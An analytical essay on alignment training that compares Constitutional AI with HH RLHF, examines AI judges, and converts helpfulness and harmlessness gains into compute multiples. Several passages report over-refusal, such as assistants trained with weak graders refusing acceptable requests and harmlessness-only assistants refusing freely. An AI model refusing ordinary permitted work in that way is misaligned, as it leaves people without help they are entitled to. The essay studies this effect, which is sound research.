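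Yuan and colleagues rewarded replies between a full answer and a refusal, and they also changed the policy on wrongdoing. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for something illegal, and it is now whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model can answer a question about car thieves' methods with a broad overview of the well-known ones.

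The controlled comparison described earlier found gains in both safety and helpfulness. It used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT conversations, with four replies to each. Both versions presumably relied on AI judgements during training, since the new method mainly changes what the reward measures. If so, the improvement came from the standard and how the reward enforced it, not from the type of labeller.

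This is strong evidence that specification matters, but the grading may have favoured the new method. A reasoning model graded the replies for compliance with the relevant policy. If the grader used the new policy, the older method was at a disadvantage because it had been trained to a different standard, much as HH RLHF was when the crowdworkers started penalising evasion. Yuan and colleagues also used human reviewers, which helps, though people following the same policy would favour the same kind of reply.

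They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, and found broadly similar patterns. But these two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, any of which could explain a lower rate of harmful replies in the newer one. The same problem affects any comparison between successive commercial models unless the developer also trains a matched model without the change being tested.

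### When the AI judge is too weak

AI feedback can fail if the grader isn't capable enough to apply the standard. Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on their yes-or-no statements, and accuracy rose with size from 44 percent to 68, 75 and 94 percent. When they used these graders to train assistants, safety stayed about the same across the four sizes, but assistants with weaker graders refused more acceptable requests. A developer who measured only harmful replies could have missed this loss of helpfulness.

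Lee and colleagues found a similar effect of model size in judging summaries. PaLM 2 Large agreed with people 78 percent of the time and PaLM 2 Extra-Small only 63 percent. The small model's choice often depended on the order of the two summaries. When they were swapped, it chose the same position 56 percent of the time. In Bao and colleagues' study, the 7-billion-parameter judge failed to give a usable verdict on about 21 percent of harmlessness pairs, even with their improved procedure. Kundu and colleagues found that the general principle worked against traits such as a desire for power only at 175 billion parameters, although smaller preference models could detect ordinary harm fairly well.

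A failed attempt to reproduce Constitutional AI on a small open model would be weak evidence against the method, because it could mean either that AI feedback doesn't work or only that the small model couldn't judge well enough. One could test this by keeping the small assistant and replacing its judge with a larger model. But if a small assistant improves when a large model judges it, the gain may reflect the judge's greater ability, and a developer whose best model has to judge itself may not get the same result.

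### The best case for each explanation

The best argument that AI feedback causes the improvement starts with Lee and colleagues' finding that AI labels did better than human labels on harmlessness. Both sets of labels covered the same replies, people did the final judging, and there was no special penalty for evasion. Both preference models also lacked the same examples of well-explained refusals, so the gap in Anthropic's data can't explain the difference. On helpfulness, the two kinds of labels were about equal. If these results carried over to a single assistant, replacing human harmlessness labels with AI ones would make it safer without making it less helpful, which is the pattern reported in 2022. Lee and colleagues also estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels, so a developer can afford to cover many more kinds of reply.

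Lee and colleagues' result comes from two separate assistants, so it is weak evidence that a single assistant can become both more helpful and more harmless. An assistant trained only to be harmless never has to answer ordinary requests well, so it can refuse freely. The result is compatible with a better tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness, but also with a shift towards caution under the same tradeoff.

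The best argument for specification is that it can explain gains in both helpfulness and harmlessness without a change of labeller. Yuan and colleagues got safer and more helpful replies by changing the policy and the reward. Dai and colleagues got better human labels by asking clearer questions. In Mu and colleagues' experiment, where people and AI followed the same detailed policy, the model trained on human labels was safer, and that model's worst fault came from the choice of examples. Specification also fits the clearest difference between RL-CAI and HH RLHF, which is that RL-CAI explains its refusals, as several of the 2022 principles favoured.

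This argument also has a gap, because none of these studies gave crowdworkers Anthropic's 2022 principles and trained an assistant on their choices. People might apply a list of principles less consistently than a language model does, in which case the principles would help only if an AI applied them. Mu and colleagues describe a similar problem. They had to audit human labels weekly and keep clarifying the instructions, whereas a correction to the AI grader's instructions applied to all the data immediately.

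Specification is a more likely explanation than AI labels for the drop in evasiveness, though AI labels may explain some of the drop in harm. The evidence that AI labels alone improve both helpfulness and harmlessness is weak, because the study that best isolates the labeller's effect didn't measure both in the same assistant.

### An experiment that could separate them

A clean test would cross the two main explanations, giving four assistants:

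| Standard | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| "Choose the less harmful reply" | A | B |
| Detailed written principles | C | D |

All four assistants would start from the same model and use the same prompts, the same number of labels and the same reward for helpfulness. They would also use the same labelled replies, including harmful answers, bare refusals and explained refusals to each harmful prompt. Otherwise a gap in the examples could again be mistaken for a fault in the labeller. The researchers would train each assistant with several weights on harmlessness, to compare frontiers instead of single models. Raters would judge separately whether a reply is harmful and whether it is evasive.

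If AI judgement is the cause, B should beat A and D should beat C. If specification is the cause, C and D should be about equal and both should beat A and B. If AI labels help only when the rules are long or complicated, D should beat C, but B should be no better than A. A fifth assistant, whose replies an AI scores directly during training, would show how much of the benefit comes from immediate feedback.

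Such a test would need about 4,100 comparisons at one weight, roughly half the number of harmlessness comparisons Anthropic collected for the original experiment. By the standard-error formula given earlier, a measured gap of 30 points between two closely matched assistants is statistically significant with about 510 independent comparisons. To find out whether the advantage of AI labels is 30 points larger under detailed principles, the researchers would have to compare two gaps, which takes about 1,030 comparisons for each. They would still miss a true difference of that size half the time. Doubling both numbers, to reach the total of about 4,100, would raise the chance of detecting it to about 80 percent. Testing several weights, or having workers rate many replies in the same conversation, would require many more comparisons.

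## Compute multiples for capability scores and for preference scores

Even if such an experiment identified the cause, its result would be in Elo points, which a developer can't weigh against a budget. Capability tests have a similar problem. Ten more percentage points on a maths test may be a much larger or a smaller improvement than ten more on a general knowledge quiz. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) deals with this by converting improvements into training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed techniques that developers apply after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, and estimated how much more pretraining would have raised the same score by the same amount.

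They call their measure the compute-equivalent gain. Calculating it takes four steps:

1. Train a model by the old method with compute $C$ and measure its performance $p$.
2. Train a model by the new method with the same compute and measure its performance $p^*$.
3. Find the compute $C'$ at which the old method also reaches $p^*$.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$.

A gain of 5 means that the old method would need five times as much compute to match the new one, and a gain of 1 means that the new method makes no difference. A gain below 1 means that the new method made the model worse, and the ratio is then an alignment tax measured in training compute. The old score $p$ isn't used in the ratio and only shows whether the new method improved anything. That check matters for one of the InstructGPT figures.

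In one example, a model writes 100 solutions to each mathematical word problem, and a second network, called a verifier, picks the one that looks most likely to be right. With a verifier, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters solved more problems than a version with 175 billion that had no verifier. All the GPT-3 models learned from the same amount of text, so their training compute is proportional to their size, and Davidson and colleagues put the ratio between these two at 26. The gain is more than 26 because the small model did better than the large one, so matching it without a verifier would take an even larger model, which nobody tested.

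A second example needs an extra assumption. The first verifiers learned only whether a final answer was right, and later ones learned from people who had checked every step. This raised accuracy by about 8 points. With the older kind of verifier, a model with roughly 200 times as much pretraining compute scored 72 percent, against 52 percent for the smaller model. If accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then 8 of those 20 points are worth

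$$200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

times the compute. But if the first tenfold increase in compute had brought only 4 of the 20 points, the gain would have been more than 10.

### Matching needs only an order

The first example needs only the order of the scores. Matching, like dominance, survives any rescaling that preserves this order, because for any increasing function $g$,

$$g(S_{\text{old}}(C')) = g(S_{\text{new}}(C)) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad S_{\text{old}}(C') = S_{\text{new}}(C)$$

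where $S$ is the score a method reaches with a given amount of compute. Elo ratings are therefore no obstacle in themselves. A developer could train larger and larger models by the old method until raters preferred one of them to the new model exactly half the time, and the compute for that model would be $C'$. This would require neither a meaningful zero point nor any assumption that a 50-point gap means the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom. It would require that the old method's rating keeps rising with compute, and that the same raters judge all the models.

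Equal intervals start to matter when no old model happens to match the new one. Suppose that two models trained by the old method with 1 and 100 units of compute have Elo ratings of 0 and 200, and that a model trained by the new method with 1 unit falls somewhere else. One can draw a straight line through the two old models in Elo points, or in win rates against the weaker of them:

| New model's rating | Gain from the order alone | Straight line in Elo | Straight line in win rates |
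|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | between 1 and 100 | 10 | 12 |
| 300 | more than 100 | 1,000 | about 490 |

In this example, the choice of scale hardly matters between the two old models. Beyond them, it changes the answer by a factor of two, and the ratings don't show which line is right.

Extrapolating from capability scores can go wrong in the same way. Minerva is a version of Google's language model PaLM with extra training on scientific papers. On a set of difficult maths problems, Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat PaLM with 540 billion, which implies a compute gain of more than 67 times. Fitting a straight line to scores against the logarithm of compute gives a gain of 1,700 times instead, or 1,200,000 times when Minerva also takes the most common of many answers. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high, and their main table gives only the lower bounds.

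### How the multiple changes with scale

A compute multiple measured at one scale may not hold at another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small networks that predict text. It compared the Transformer, the design behind current chat models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. It measured loss, the error in predicting the next piece of text, minus the part that no model could remove. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

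The multiple grows because the two designs improve at different rates. If the remaining loss $\ell$ falls as a power of compute, $\ell = A\,C^{-\alpha}$, then

$$\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}} \propto \ell^{-(1/\alpha_{\text{old}} - 1/\alpha_{\text{new}})}$$

The fitted exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. By this formula, reducing the loss from 3.4 to 2.5 should multiply the gain by 3.6, which is close to what Gundlach and colleagues measured. The multiple is the same at every scale only when the exponents are equal. Several changes researchers have made to the Transformer since 2017 nearly meet this condition, because together they changed the exponent only slightly.

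Small differences in exponents have large effects when curves are extrapolated far. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM from all the innovations they considered. When they varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent either way, keeping the curve fixed at a compute level they had tested, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate over most of the range.

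When a compute multiple varies with scale, it also depends on whether the comparison starts from the new method or the old one. Suppose a new model with one unit of compute matches an old model with ten units. The multiple measured from that new model is 10. If an old model with one unit matches a new model with a fifth of a unit, the multiple measured from that old model is 5. Davidson and colleagues start from the new model and Gundlach and colleagues from the old one, so their multiples can differ even when they describe the same pair of curves.

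The choice of old method matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use the same technique, which makes them twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at every size. The gain from these models grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. A multiple for Constitutional AI would also depend on the old method. If that were pretraining alone, the multiple would mostly measure the gain from any preference training, so the comparison has to be with the best-tuned version of HH RLHF. When a study included several baselines, Davidson and colleagues similarly used the strongest one, which gives the smallest gain.

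If the old method stops improving before it reaches the new method's score, there is no $C'$ and the multiple is undefined. This matters little for text prediction, where loss has fallen steadily with compute, but human ratings are less predictable.

### Elo and compute in a board game

In some games, Elo does rise regularly with compute. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex by having them play against themselves. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Jones saved copies of the networks throughout training, had each pair of copies play 1,024 games, and fitted Elo ratings to the results.

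Between beginner's play and near-perfect play, the best rating available rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. A lead of $\Delta E$ points in that range therefore converts to a compute multiple of

$$10^{\Delta E/500}$$

so 100 points are worth 1.6 times the compute, and doubling the compute is worth 150 points. By the Elo formula that is a win rate of 70 percent, which Jones describes as roughly two thirds.

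He compares this with a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with compute $C_A$ beats one with $C_B$ with probability

$$\frac{C_A}{C_A+C_B} = \frac{1}{1+C_B/C_A}$$

This is the Elo formula with a lead of $400\log_{10}(C_A/C_B)$, so each tenfold increase in compute adds exactly 400 points. The gain is a little larger in Hex. Jones calls the resemblance serendipity until someone finds it in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reviews similar results for Connect Four and Pentago, where Bradley-Terry playing strength grew as a power of compute.

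These games have three features that human taste lacks. First, the rules determine the winner. Two people watching the same game of Hex can't disagree about who won, but two raters can prefer different replies for good reasons. Kundu and colleagues' results on evasion showed that changing the raters' instructions can even reverse a ranking.

The second is that the networks are trained to win, which is what their rating measures. Pretraining a language model improves its prediction of text. Raters may prefer the resulting assistant because it knows more and makes fewer mistakes, but nothing guarantees a steady number of Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. A larger model trained on flawed preference data might learn the flaws more thoroughly. HH RLHF's harmlessness rating fell as training continued, though that training was reinforcement learning, not pretraining. Anthropic's ratings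 of assistants of different sizes are more direct evidence.

The third is that Hex has a known best level of play. Jones fixed zero on his scale at the level of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to nine by nine. Ratings level off there, and a network that already plays perfectly gains nothing from more compute, so a compute multiple makes no sense beyond that point. When the best play is known, ratings can also be checked with solvers, programs that work out the correct moves, but nobody has a solver for helpfulness. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) recalculated its networks' ratings using only games that involved solvers and found almost the same relationship between network size and Elo.

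### Paying the tax when the model answers

A developer can also make up for a worse model by using more compute on each answer, such as by generating several and keeping the best. Leike uses this extra compute to measure the performance tax. Like the compute-equivalent gain, this measure depends on matching performance, so it works with ratings as well as test scores. It also assumes that extra attempts can recover the performance lost to alignment, and that the developer has a way to identify the best attempt.

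In Hex, Jones found that training compute and search during play could be traded at a stable rate, with ten times as much training compute replacing about fifteen times as much search. At that rate, needing twice as much compute for each move is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.8 in training compute. There is no reason to expect the same rate for chat assistants, and even a correct rate wouldn't make the two equal in money, because a developer pays for training once but pays for answers as long as people use the model. For example, training the verifier for word problems took about 0.05 percent of the original training compute, but writing and checking 100 solutions makes every answer take about 200 times as much compute.

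Leike would accept very large taxes for alignment research, but they are affordable only if the research costs little before the tax. If the research costs 1 percent as much as developing the next model, a 1,000 percent tax raises that to 11 percent.

### Where the InstructGPT multiples come from

The highest gain in Davidson and colleagues' summary table, more than 3,900, is for the preference score of InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on good answers that contractors had written, then applied RLHF using the contractors' rankings. OpenAI did this for models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and measured how often contractors preferred each model's answers to those of a fixed reference model.

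Davidson and colleagues read two comparisons off the resulting graph. Fine-tuning on examples improved on GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt by more than a 30-fold increase in size did. RLHF then improved on fine-tuning by more than a 130-fold increase did. Multiplying the two gives 3,900. (A footnote to the same calculation has 4 × 130 = 520, without explaining the 4.)

The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT also beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in a direct comparison, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. That result depends only on which model ranked higher, and the two differ in size by a factor of 135. A multiple of 3,900 would require that the small InstructGPT would match a prompted GPT-3 with about 5 trillion parameters, a model nobody has trained.

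Multiplying gains is generally risky. When Gundlach and colleagues measured improvements one at a time, the product of the gains was 21.7, but the improvements together gave a gain of only 7.9. The InstructGPT figures largely avoid this problem because the second gain was measured on top of the first. They still depend on the assumption that the 30-fold gain from fine-tuning, which presumably comes from comparing the 6-billion- and 175-billion-parameter models, would be just as large at the next step up in scale. The LSTM results show how wrong such assumptions about scale can be.

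Even the factor of 135 needs correcting, because the definition requires models that make the best use of their compute. Every GPT-3 model was trained on 300 billion word fragments, or 231 per parameter for the smallest model here and fewer than 2 for the largest. Later research recommended about 20 per parameter. Gundlach and colleagues reproduce a formula from that research that predicts a model's loss from its size and amount of training text. By this formula, a model that balanced the two well could match the loss of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with about a third of its compute, and that of the 1.3-billion-parameter model with about five sixths. This lowers the factor of 135 to about 53 and the factor of 30 to about 10. These corrections are rough because the formula comes from models trained on different text, but they reduce the product from 3,900 to around 500.

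Davidson and colleagues call the preference figure overly optimistic, because RLHF trains directly for what the raters prefer. Ouyang and colleagues' results partly answer this concern. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, and the results hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3. The preference therefore wasn't limited to the people who supplied the training data, but it was still a preference for following instructions, which GPT-3 had never been trained to do.

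The figure is so high mainly because size did very little to make GPT-3 follow instructions, so almost any effective method would look equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. On the same graph, a good prompt improved GPT-3 more than a 130-fold increase in size did. Including that step and multiplying again would put InstructGPT's gain over unprompted GPT-3 at 130 × 30 × 130, or about half a million. Direct comparisons at equal size show large but ordinary leads. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 percent of the time and to prompted GPT-3 71 percent of the time, which correspond to leads of about 300 and 156 Elo points.

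The table gives a gain of more than 130 for "some other NLP benchmarks", which are automatic tests of language skills. The figure comes from three tests on which the 1.3-billion InstructGPT scored higher than the 175-billion GPT-3. Two of them, CNN/DM and TLDR, test summarising. The third, TruthfulQA, uses questions that invite common misconceptions. The figure for this test is hard to reconcile with Ouyang and colleagues' report that their main 1.3-billion model did slightly *worse* on it than a GPT-3 of the same size. Davidson and colleagues may have used another version of the model. Or both statements may be true, if larger versions of GPT-3 were less truthful. The formula would then give InstructGPT a gain of more than 130 on a test where the new training had lowered the score.

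### What preference training does to other scores

On many other tests InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3, and on some it did worse. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered scores on reading comprehension, choosing sensible endings to short passages, and translation from French. They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, which left the contractors' preferences about the same. GPT-3 still did better on two reading tests and on translation. A stronger penalty on drift, the $\lambda$ in the RLHF objective, worked less well because it reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading scores. InstructGPT's training therefore had a compute multiple well above 1 for preference scores but somewhat below 1 for several capability scores.

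In Bai and colleagues' study at Anthropic from the next month, small models' scores fell after RLHF and large models' scores rose, with the gains coming on tests without worked examples. When the prompt included examples, the large models did about as well after RLHF as before. Preference training seems to have partly substituted for a good prompt by making the model's existing abilities easier to elicit. For these tests, the compute multiple would be below 1 for small models and above 1 for large ones, or close to 1 for large ones that see examples first. Askell and colleagues had found that the benefits of milder interventions also increased with model size.

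Models first trained on code became better at programming after RLHF. Adding summarisation to the preference data did not harm the summaries or the ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Recent studies of reasoning models are less encouraging. Training a model to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers can weaken the safety behaviour it started with. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that reasoning training made models more capable but less safe, and that safety training afterwards restored their safety but removed some of their reasoning ability. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the training data that made the models safest also reduced their general abilities the most.

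The survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which would rule out Anthropic's 2022 bonuses. *SAVeR²* (2026) avoids this by counting only an actual drop in reasoning performance. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists some remedies that have reduced the loss, including shorter chains of reasoning in the safety examples and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. The survey says earlier remedies still left a slight loss.

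All these definitions measure the tax in test scores. Converting it to compute would require training a series of unaligned reasoning models with different budgets to find which one matches the aligned model's score. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move from conventional to reasoning models was worth about ten times the pretraining compute. If safety training cancelled half of that gain on a logarithmic scale, the tax would be about a factor of three in compute. A slight loss in score could correspond to a much smaller factor, or to a larger one on a test where scores rise slowly with compute.

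### Whether the two kinds of multiple are comparable

The case for comparing preference multiples with capability multiples is that both are the same ratio, $C'/C$, found in the same way. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same result by the old method. Capability multiples aren't uniform either, since they vary by test and model. Davidson and colleagues found that letting a model use tools was worth more than 20 times the compute on some tests and nothing on translation. For chain of thought, they found multiples of 9 or more on several tests with one family of models, but only 1.2 to 2 on most tests with another. Anyone who accepts a multiple of 9 on a maths test as meaningful has little reason to reject a multiple of 9 based on these raters' preferences just because people do the scoring.

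Preference scores may be closer than capability scores to what customers pay for. Of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from users, about 57 percent were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18 percent were for classification or answering questions, the tasks that automatic tests mostly cover.

Unlike a preference multiple, a capability multiple usually implies broad improvement. More pretraining improves a model at nearly everything, so people tend to read "equivalent to ten times the compute" as a claim about the whole model. Read that way, the figure of 3,900 would put the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT on a par with a model trained with about $9 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. That is nearly half of what Davidson and colleagues assume for GPT-4, yet this InstructGPT model is clearly far less capable than GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues warn that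 gains on a single test can mislead in this way, but the danger is greater for preferences, because a model can become much more pleasant to use without learning anything new.

The researchers who developed these measures were also wary of applying them to alignment. Davidson and colleagues' procedure excludes tests of safety, fairness and alignment because they are less related to capability. It also excludes results graded by a language model, though it allows InstructGPT's preference ratings. Gundlach and colleagues name constitutional AI among methods that make a model more useful without making pretraining more efficient. They are right, so the multiple can't be read as a gain in pretraining efficiency. But a method that leaves pretraining unchanged can still save a developer from needing a larger model to satisfy the same raters.

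Comparing a preference multiple with a capability multiple therefore shows which method would take more pretraining compute to replace, but not which improved its model more. If one method has a preference multiple of 4 and another has a multiple of 4 on a maths test, replacing either with extra pretraining would take the same factor of compute, provided that both figures apply at the same scale and both baselines were well tuned. The multiples also cover only compute, which can be a small part of a method's total cost. Davidson and colleagues put the compute for training InstructGPT at about 0.3 percent of GPT-3's, while Leike's rough guess for the whole project, including staff and contractors, is 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost.

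A developer also can't multiply a gain on one scale by a loss on another. Suppose a safety method has a compute multiple of 3 on helpfulness ratings and 0.8 on a reasoning test. The product, 2.4, isn't the multiple of compute at which the old method would match the new model overall. With three times the compute, the old method would match the new model's helpfulness but exceed its reasoning score. With 0.8 times the compute, it would match the reasoning score but fall short on helpfulness. Harmlessness is even harder to convert into compute, because a model trained by the old method might not become more harmless at any size.

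## One compute multiple for two axes

Davidson and colleagues and Gundlach and colleagues define compute multiples for a single score, which leaves open what to do when a method changes helpfulness and harmlessness together. The simplest extension is to make the old method match the new model on both. If the new model took compute $C$ and has helpfulness $h^*$ and harmlessness $s^*$, its joint multiple is

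$$k=\min\left\{\frac{C'}{C} : \text{some old-method model trained with } C' \text{ has } h\ge h^* \text{ and } s\ge s^*\right\}$$

A $k$ of 5 means that the old method needs five times as much compute to produce a model at least as helpful and at least as harmless as the new method's. The developer may retune the old method at each level of compute, and $C$ includes the compute the new method uses to revise answers and label replies.

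The joint multiple extends compute-equivalent gain. It is not an established measure in AI research, but economists have long used nearly the same ratio. *Λ-Returns to Scale and Individual Minimum Extrapolation Principle* (2022) defines the economists' ratio, which goes back to Debreu and Farrell in the 1950s, as the smallest factor by which a producer could multiply its inputs and still make the same outputs. For the joint multiple, the input is training compute and the outputs are the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. Farrell's factor never exceeds 1, because it measures waste by a producer that existing technology can already match. A later measure, super-efficiency, removes that limit by comparing each producer only with the others.

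Mehdiloozad and Roshdi (2014), in *Analyzing the concept of super-efficiency in data envelopment analysis*, give an example with three producers that each use one unit of input to make two goods. Their outputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). If doubling the input doubles the output, the second producer could match the third with twice the input. If production can't be scaled up like this, no amount of input would let the first two producers match the third, and economists call the problem infeasible.

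Chat assistants can't be doubled like this, because training two copies of an assistant doesn't produce a better one. So although the economists' definition applies to AI, their shortcut for estimating the effect of more input doesn't. A developer has to train larger models by the old method or make assumptions about how they would perform.

### With a fixed recipe, the larger multiple decides

Suppose the old method has one fixed recipe, meaning its data mix, its weights on the two aims and its stopping rule, and that both ratings rise with compute. It reaches the new model's helpfulness at some multiple $k_h$ and its harmlessness at some multiple $k_s$. Below the larger of these it still falls short on one axis, and above it on neither, so

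$$k=\max(k_h,\,k_s)$$

Suppose a new model scores 120 Elo points on helpfulness and 90 on harmlessness. With the same compute, the old recipe scores 100 and 50, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 100 points of helpfulness and 50 of harmlessness. Closing the 20-point gap in helpfulness takes $10^{20/100}$, or 1.6 times the compute, but this raises the old recipe's harmlessness only to 60. Closing the 40-point gap in harmlessness takes $10^{40/50}$, or 6.3 times the compute, so $k$ is 6.3.

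Averaging the two multiples understates the compute the old model would need to match the new one on both axes. Their geometric mean is 3.2, and with 3.2 times the compute the old model would be at (150, 75), still 15 points less harmless than the new one.

Harmlessness decides the result here, so $k$ would still be 6.3 if the new model's helpfulness were 150 instead of 120. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) notes a similar weakness in the epsilon-indicator, which measures how far one set of solutions falls short of another but depends on a single solution and a single objective. Reports of $k$ should therefore include $k_h$ and $k_s$.

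### Retuning the old method

With 6.3 times the compute, the old method reaches a helpfulness of 180, which is 60 points more than it needs to match the new model. A developer could trade some of that surplus for harmlessness and match the new model on both measures with less than 6.3 times the compute. How much less depends on the old method's whole frontier between helpfulness and harmlessness.

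Suppose, again hypothetically, that the frontier at compute $C_0$ is the straight line $s=100-0.5h$, so each extra point of helpfulness costs half a point of harmlessness. For any given recipe, a tenfold increase in compute adds $b_h$ points of helpfulness and $b_s$ of harmlessness. A recipe that starts at $(h_0, s_0)$ then reaches

$$h=h_0+b_h\log_{10}(C/C_0), \qquad s=s_0+b_s\log_{10}(C/C_0)$$

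Substituting these into the equation of the line gives the frontier at any level of compute:

$$s=100-0.5h+(b_s+0.5\,b_h)\log_{10}(C/C_0)$$

The new model, trained with $C_0$, is still at (120, 90). At a helpfulness of 120 the old frontier has a harmlessness of only 40, which leaves a gap of 50 points. If $b_h$ is 100, then

$$k=10^{\,50/(b_s+50)}$$

| Harmlessness gained per tenfold compute ($b_s$) | Joint multiple | Matching recipe's ratings at $C_0$ |
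|---|---|---|
| +50 | 3.2 | (70, 65) |
| 0 | 10 | (20, 90) |
| −25 | 100 | (−80, 140) |
| −50 | none | none |

Retuning cuts the multiple in the top row from 6.3 to 3.2. When extra compute doesn't change harmlessness, the fixed recipe at (100, 50) could never match the new model, but a more cautious recipe could. It would start at (20, 90), which is already harmless enough, and ten times the compute would make up the missing helpfulness. The figure of 100 in the third row is much less certain than the 3.2, because it relies on a recipe that is 200 points less helpful than the new model at the same compute, and a real frontier may not stay straight that far.

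*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives some support for a straight-line trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Across all the training configurations it tested, helpfulness fell as safety rose, and a straight line explained 77 percent of the variation. Training for both aims at once only produced another point on the same line, although the training data included models that scored highly on both. The result doesn't show how the line would move with more compute.

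A badly tuned old model can inflate the multiple. Suppose the only old model available is at (80, 40), well inside the frontier, and $b_s$ is +50. Matching the new model would take ten times the compute with this model's recipe, but 3.2 times with the best old recipe. The tenfold gain is the product of a factor of 3.2 for better tuning and a factor of 3.2 for the new method. Economists make a similar split with the Malmquist index, which divides a producer's productivity growth between two periods into a change in the producer's efficiency and a change in the technology (*Operational Research*, 2023).

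### When no multiple exists

In the last row of the table, ten times the compute makes the old models 100 points more helpful and 50 points less harmless. The developer could already trade helpfulness for harmlessness at the same rate by changing the recipe, so scaling up only moves the old method along its existing frontier. At a helpfulness of 120, its harmlessness stays at 40 however much compute the developer uses.

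Gundlach and colleagues mention a simpler case, in which a single score levels off. Here neither score has levelled off, and the old method can match either one without extra compute, but not both at once. One of its models at $C_0$ is at (120, 40), which is as helpful as the new model, and another is at (20, 90), which is as harmless. With a retuned frontier, the larger single-axis multiple is therefore a lower bound on $k$, which may be much larger or not exist at all.

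If $b_s$ is below −50, the formula gives multiples below 1. At −75, for example, an old model with a hundredth of the compute would match the new one. But a developer with $C_0$ could have trained that smaller model, so the new model wouldn't have been ahead.

If no finite multiple exists, that can be good news for the new method, since it provides something that scale doesn't. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safetywashing* that safety research should aim for improvements beyond those that come with general progress in AI. They found high rank correlations among chat models between training compute and scores based on human preferences, at 61.5 percent for Chatbot Arena and 79.8 percent for MT-Bench. They warn that developers can therefore present the benefits of a larger model as progress on safety. A low joint multiple suggests that a modest increase in scale would have brought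 the same improvement.

But a new model can lack a finite multiple even when the improvement is small. With $b_s$ at −50, a new model at (120, 41) would be one Elo point beyond the old frontier. Raters would prefer it to the old model at (120, 40) on harmlessness only 50.1 percent of the time, and it would still have no finite multiple.

It is also hard to tell whether the multiple is large or doesn't exist. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) discuss the same problem in *COCO*, for tests of optimisation algorithms. If an algorithm hasn't reached its target when a run ends, the effort spent is only a lower bound on the effort required. Similarly, if the old method still falls short at 30 times the compute, we know only that $k$, if it exists, is above 30.

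The trend up to that point is more informative. With $b_s$ at −25, old models with a helpfulness of 120 would have gained 37 points of harmlessness by then, while at −50 they would have gained none. But 37 points is roughly the smallest difference that tests of the size Anthropic ran in 2022 could detect, even if the comparisons were independent.

Some economists have substituted a large number of their own choosing when they couldn't calculate a super-efficiency score. Mehdiloozad and Roshdi object that such scores depend on the chosen number and have no economic meaning. Capping $k$ at 1,000 would have the same fault. It is better to report how far short the old method falls. In the last row of the table, it comes closest to matching both ratings at about (87, 57), 33 points short on each. This shortfall is an epsilon-indicator, which, unlike $k$, treats a point of helpfulness and a point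 of harmlessness as equally important, but is always finite.

### How sensitive the multiple is to the slopes

Even on one axis, a given Elo gain is worth more compute when extra compute adds less Elo. A 50-point gain is worth 6.8 times the compute ($10^{50/60}$) if a tenfold increase in compute adds 60 points, 3.2 times ($10^{50/100}$) if it adds 100, and 2.2 times ($10^{50/150}$) if it adds 150.

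Sampling error widens the range. We earlier estimated a margin of error of 33 points for helpfulness ratings in the 2022 tests, so a measured gain of 50 points could reflect a true gain anywhere from 17 to 83. At 100 points per tenfold increase in compute, the compute multiple is between 1.5 and 6.8. If the slope could also be anywhere from 60 to 150 points per tenfold increase, the multiple could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 24.

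Errors matter more with two axes than with one, because a fall in harmlessness can nearly cancel the benefit of a rise in helpfulness. In the linear example, the old frontier gains $b_s+50$ points of harmlessness per tenfold compute at any given level of helpfulness. When that sum is 100, $k$ is 3.2, and an error of five points either way in the sum puts $k$ between 3.0 and 3.4. When the sum is 25, the same error puts $k$ between 46 and 316. If a sum of zero is consistent with the data, the estimate of $k$ has no upper limit.

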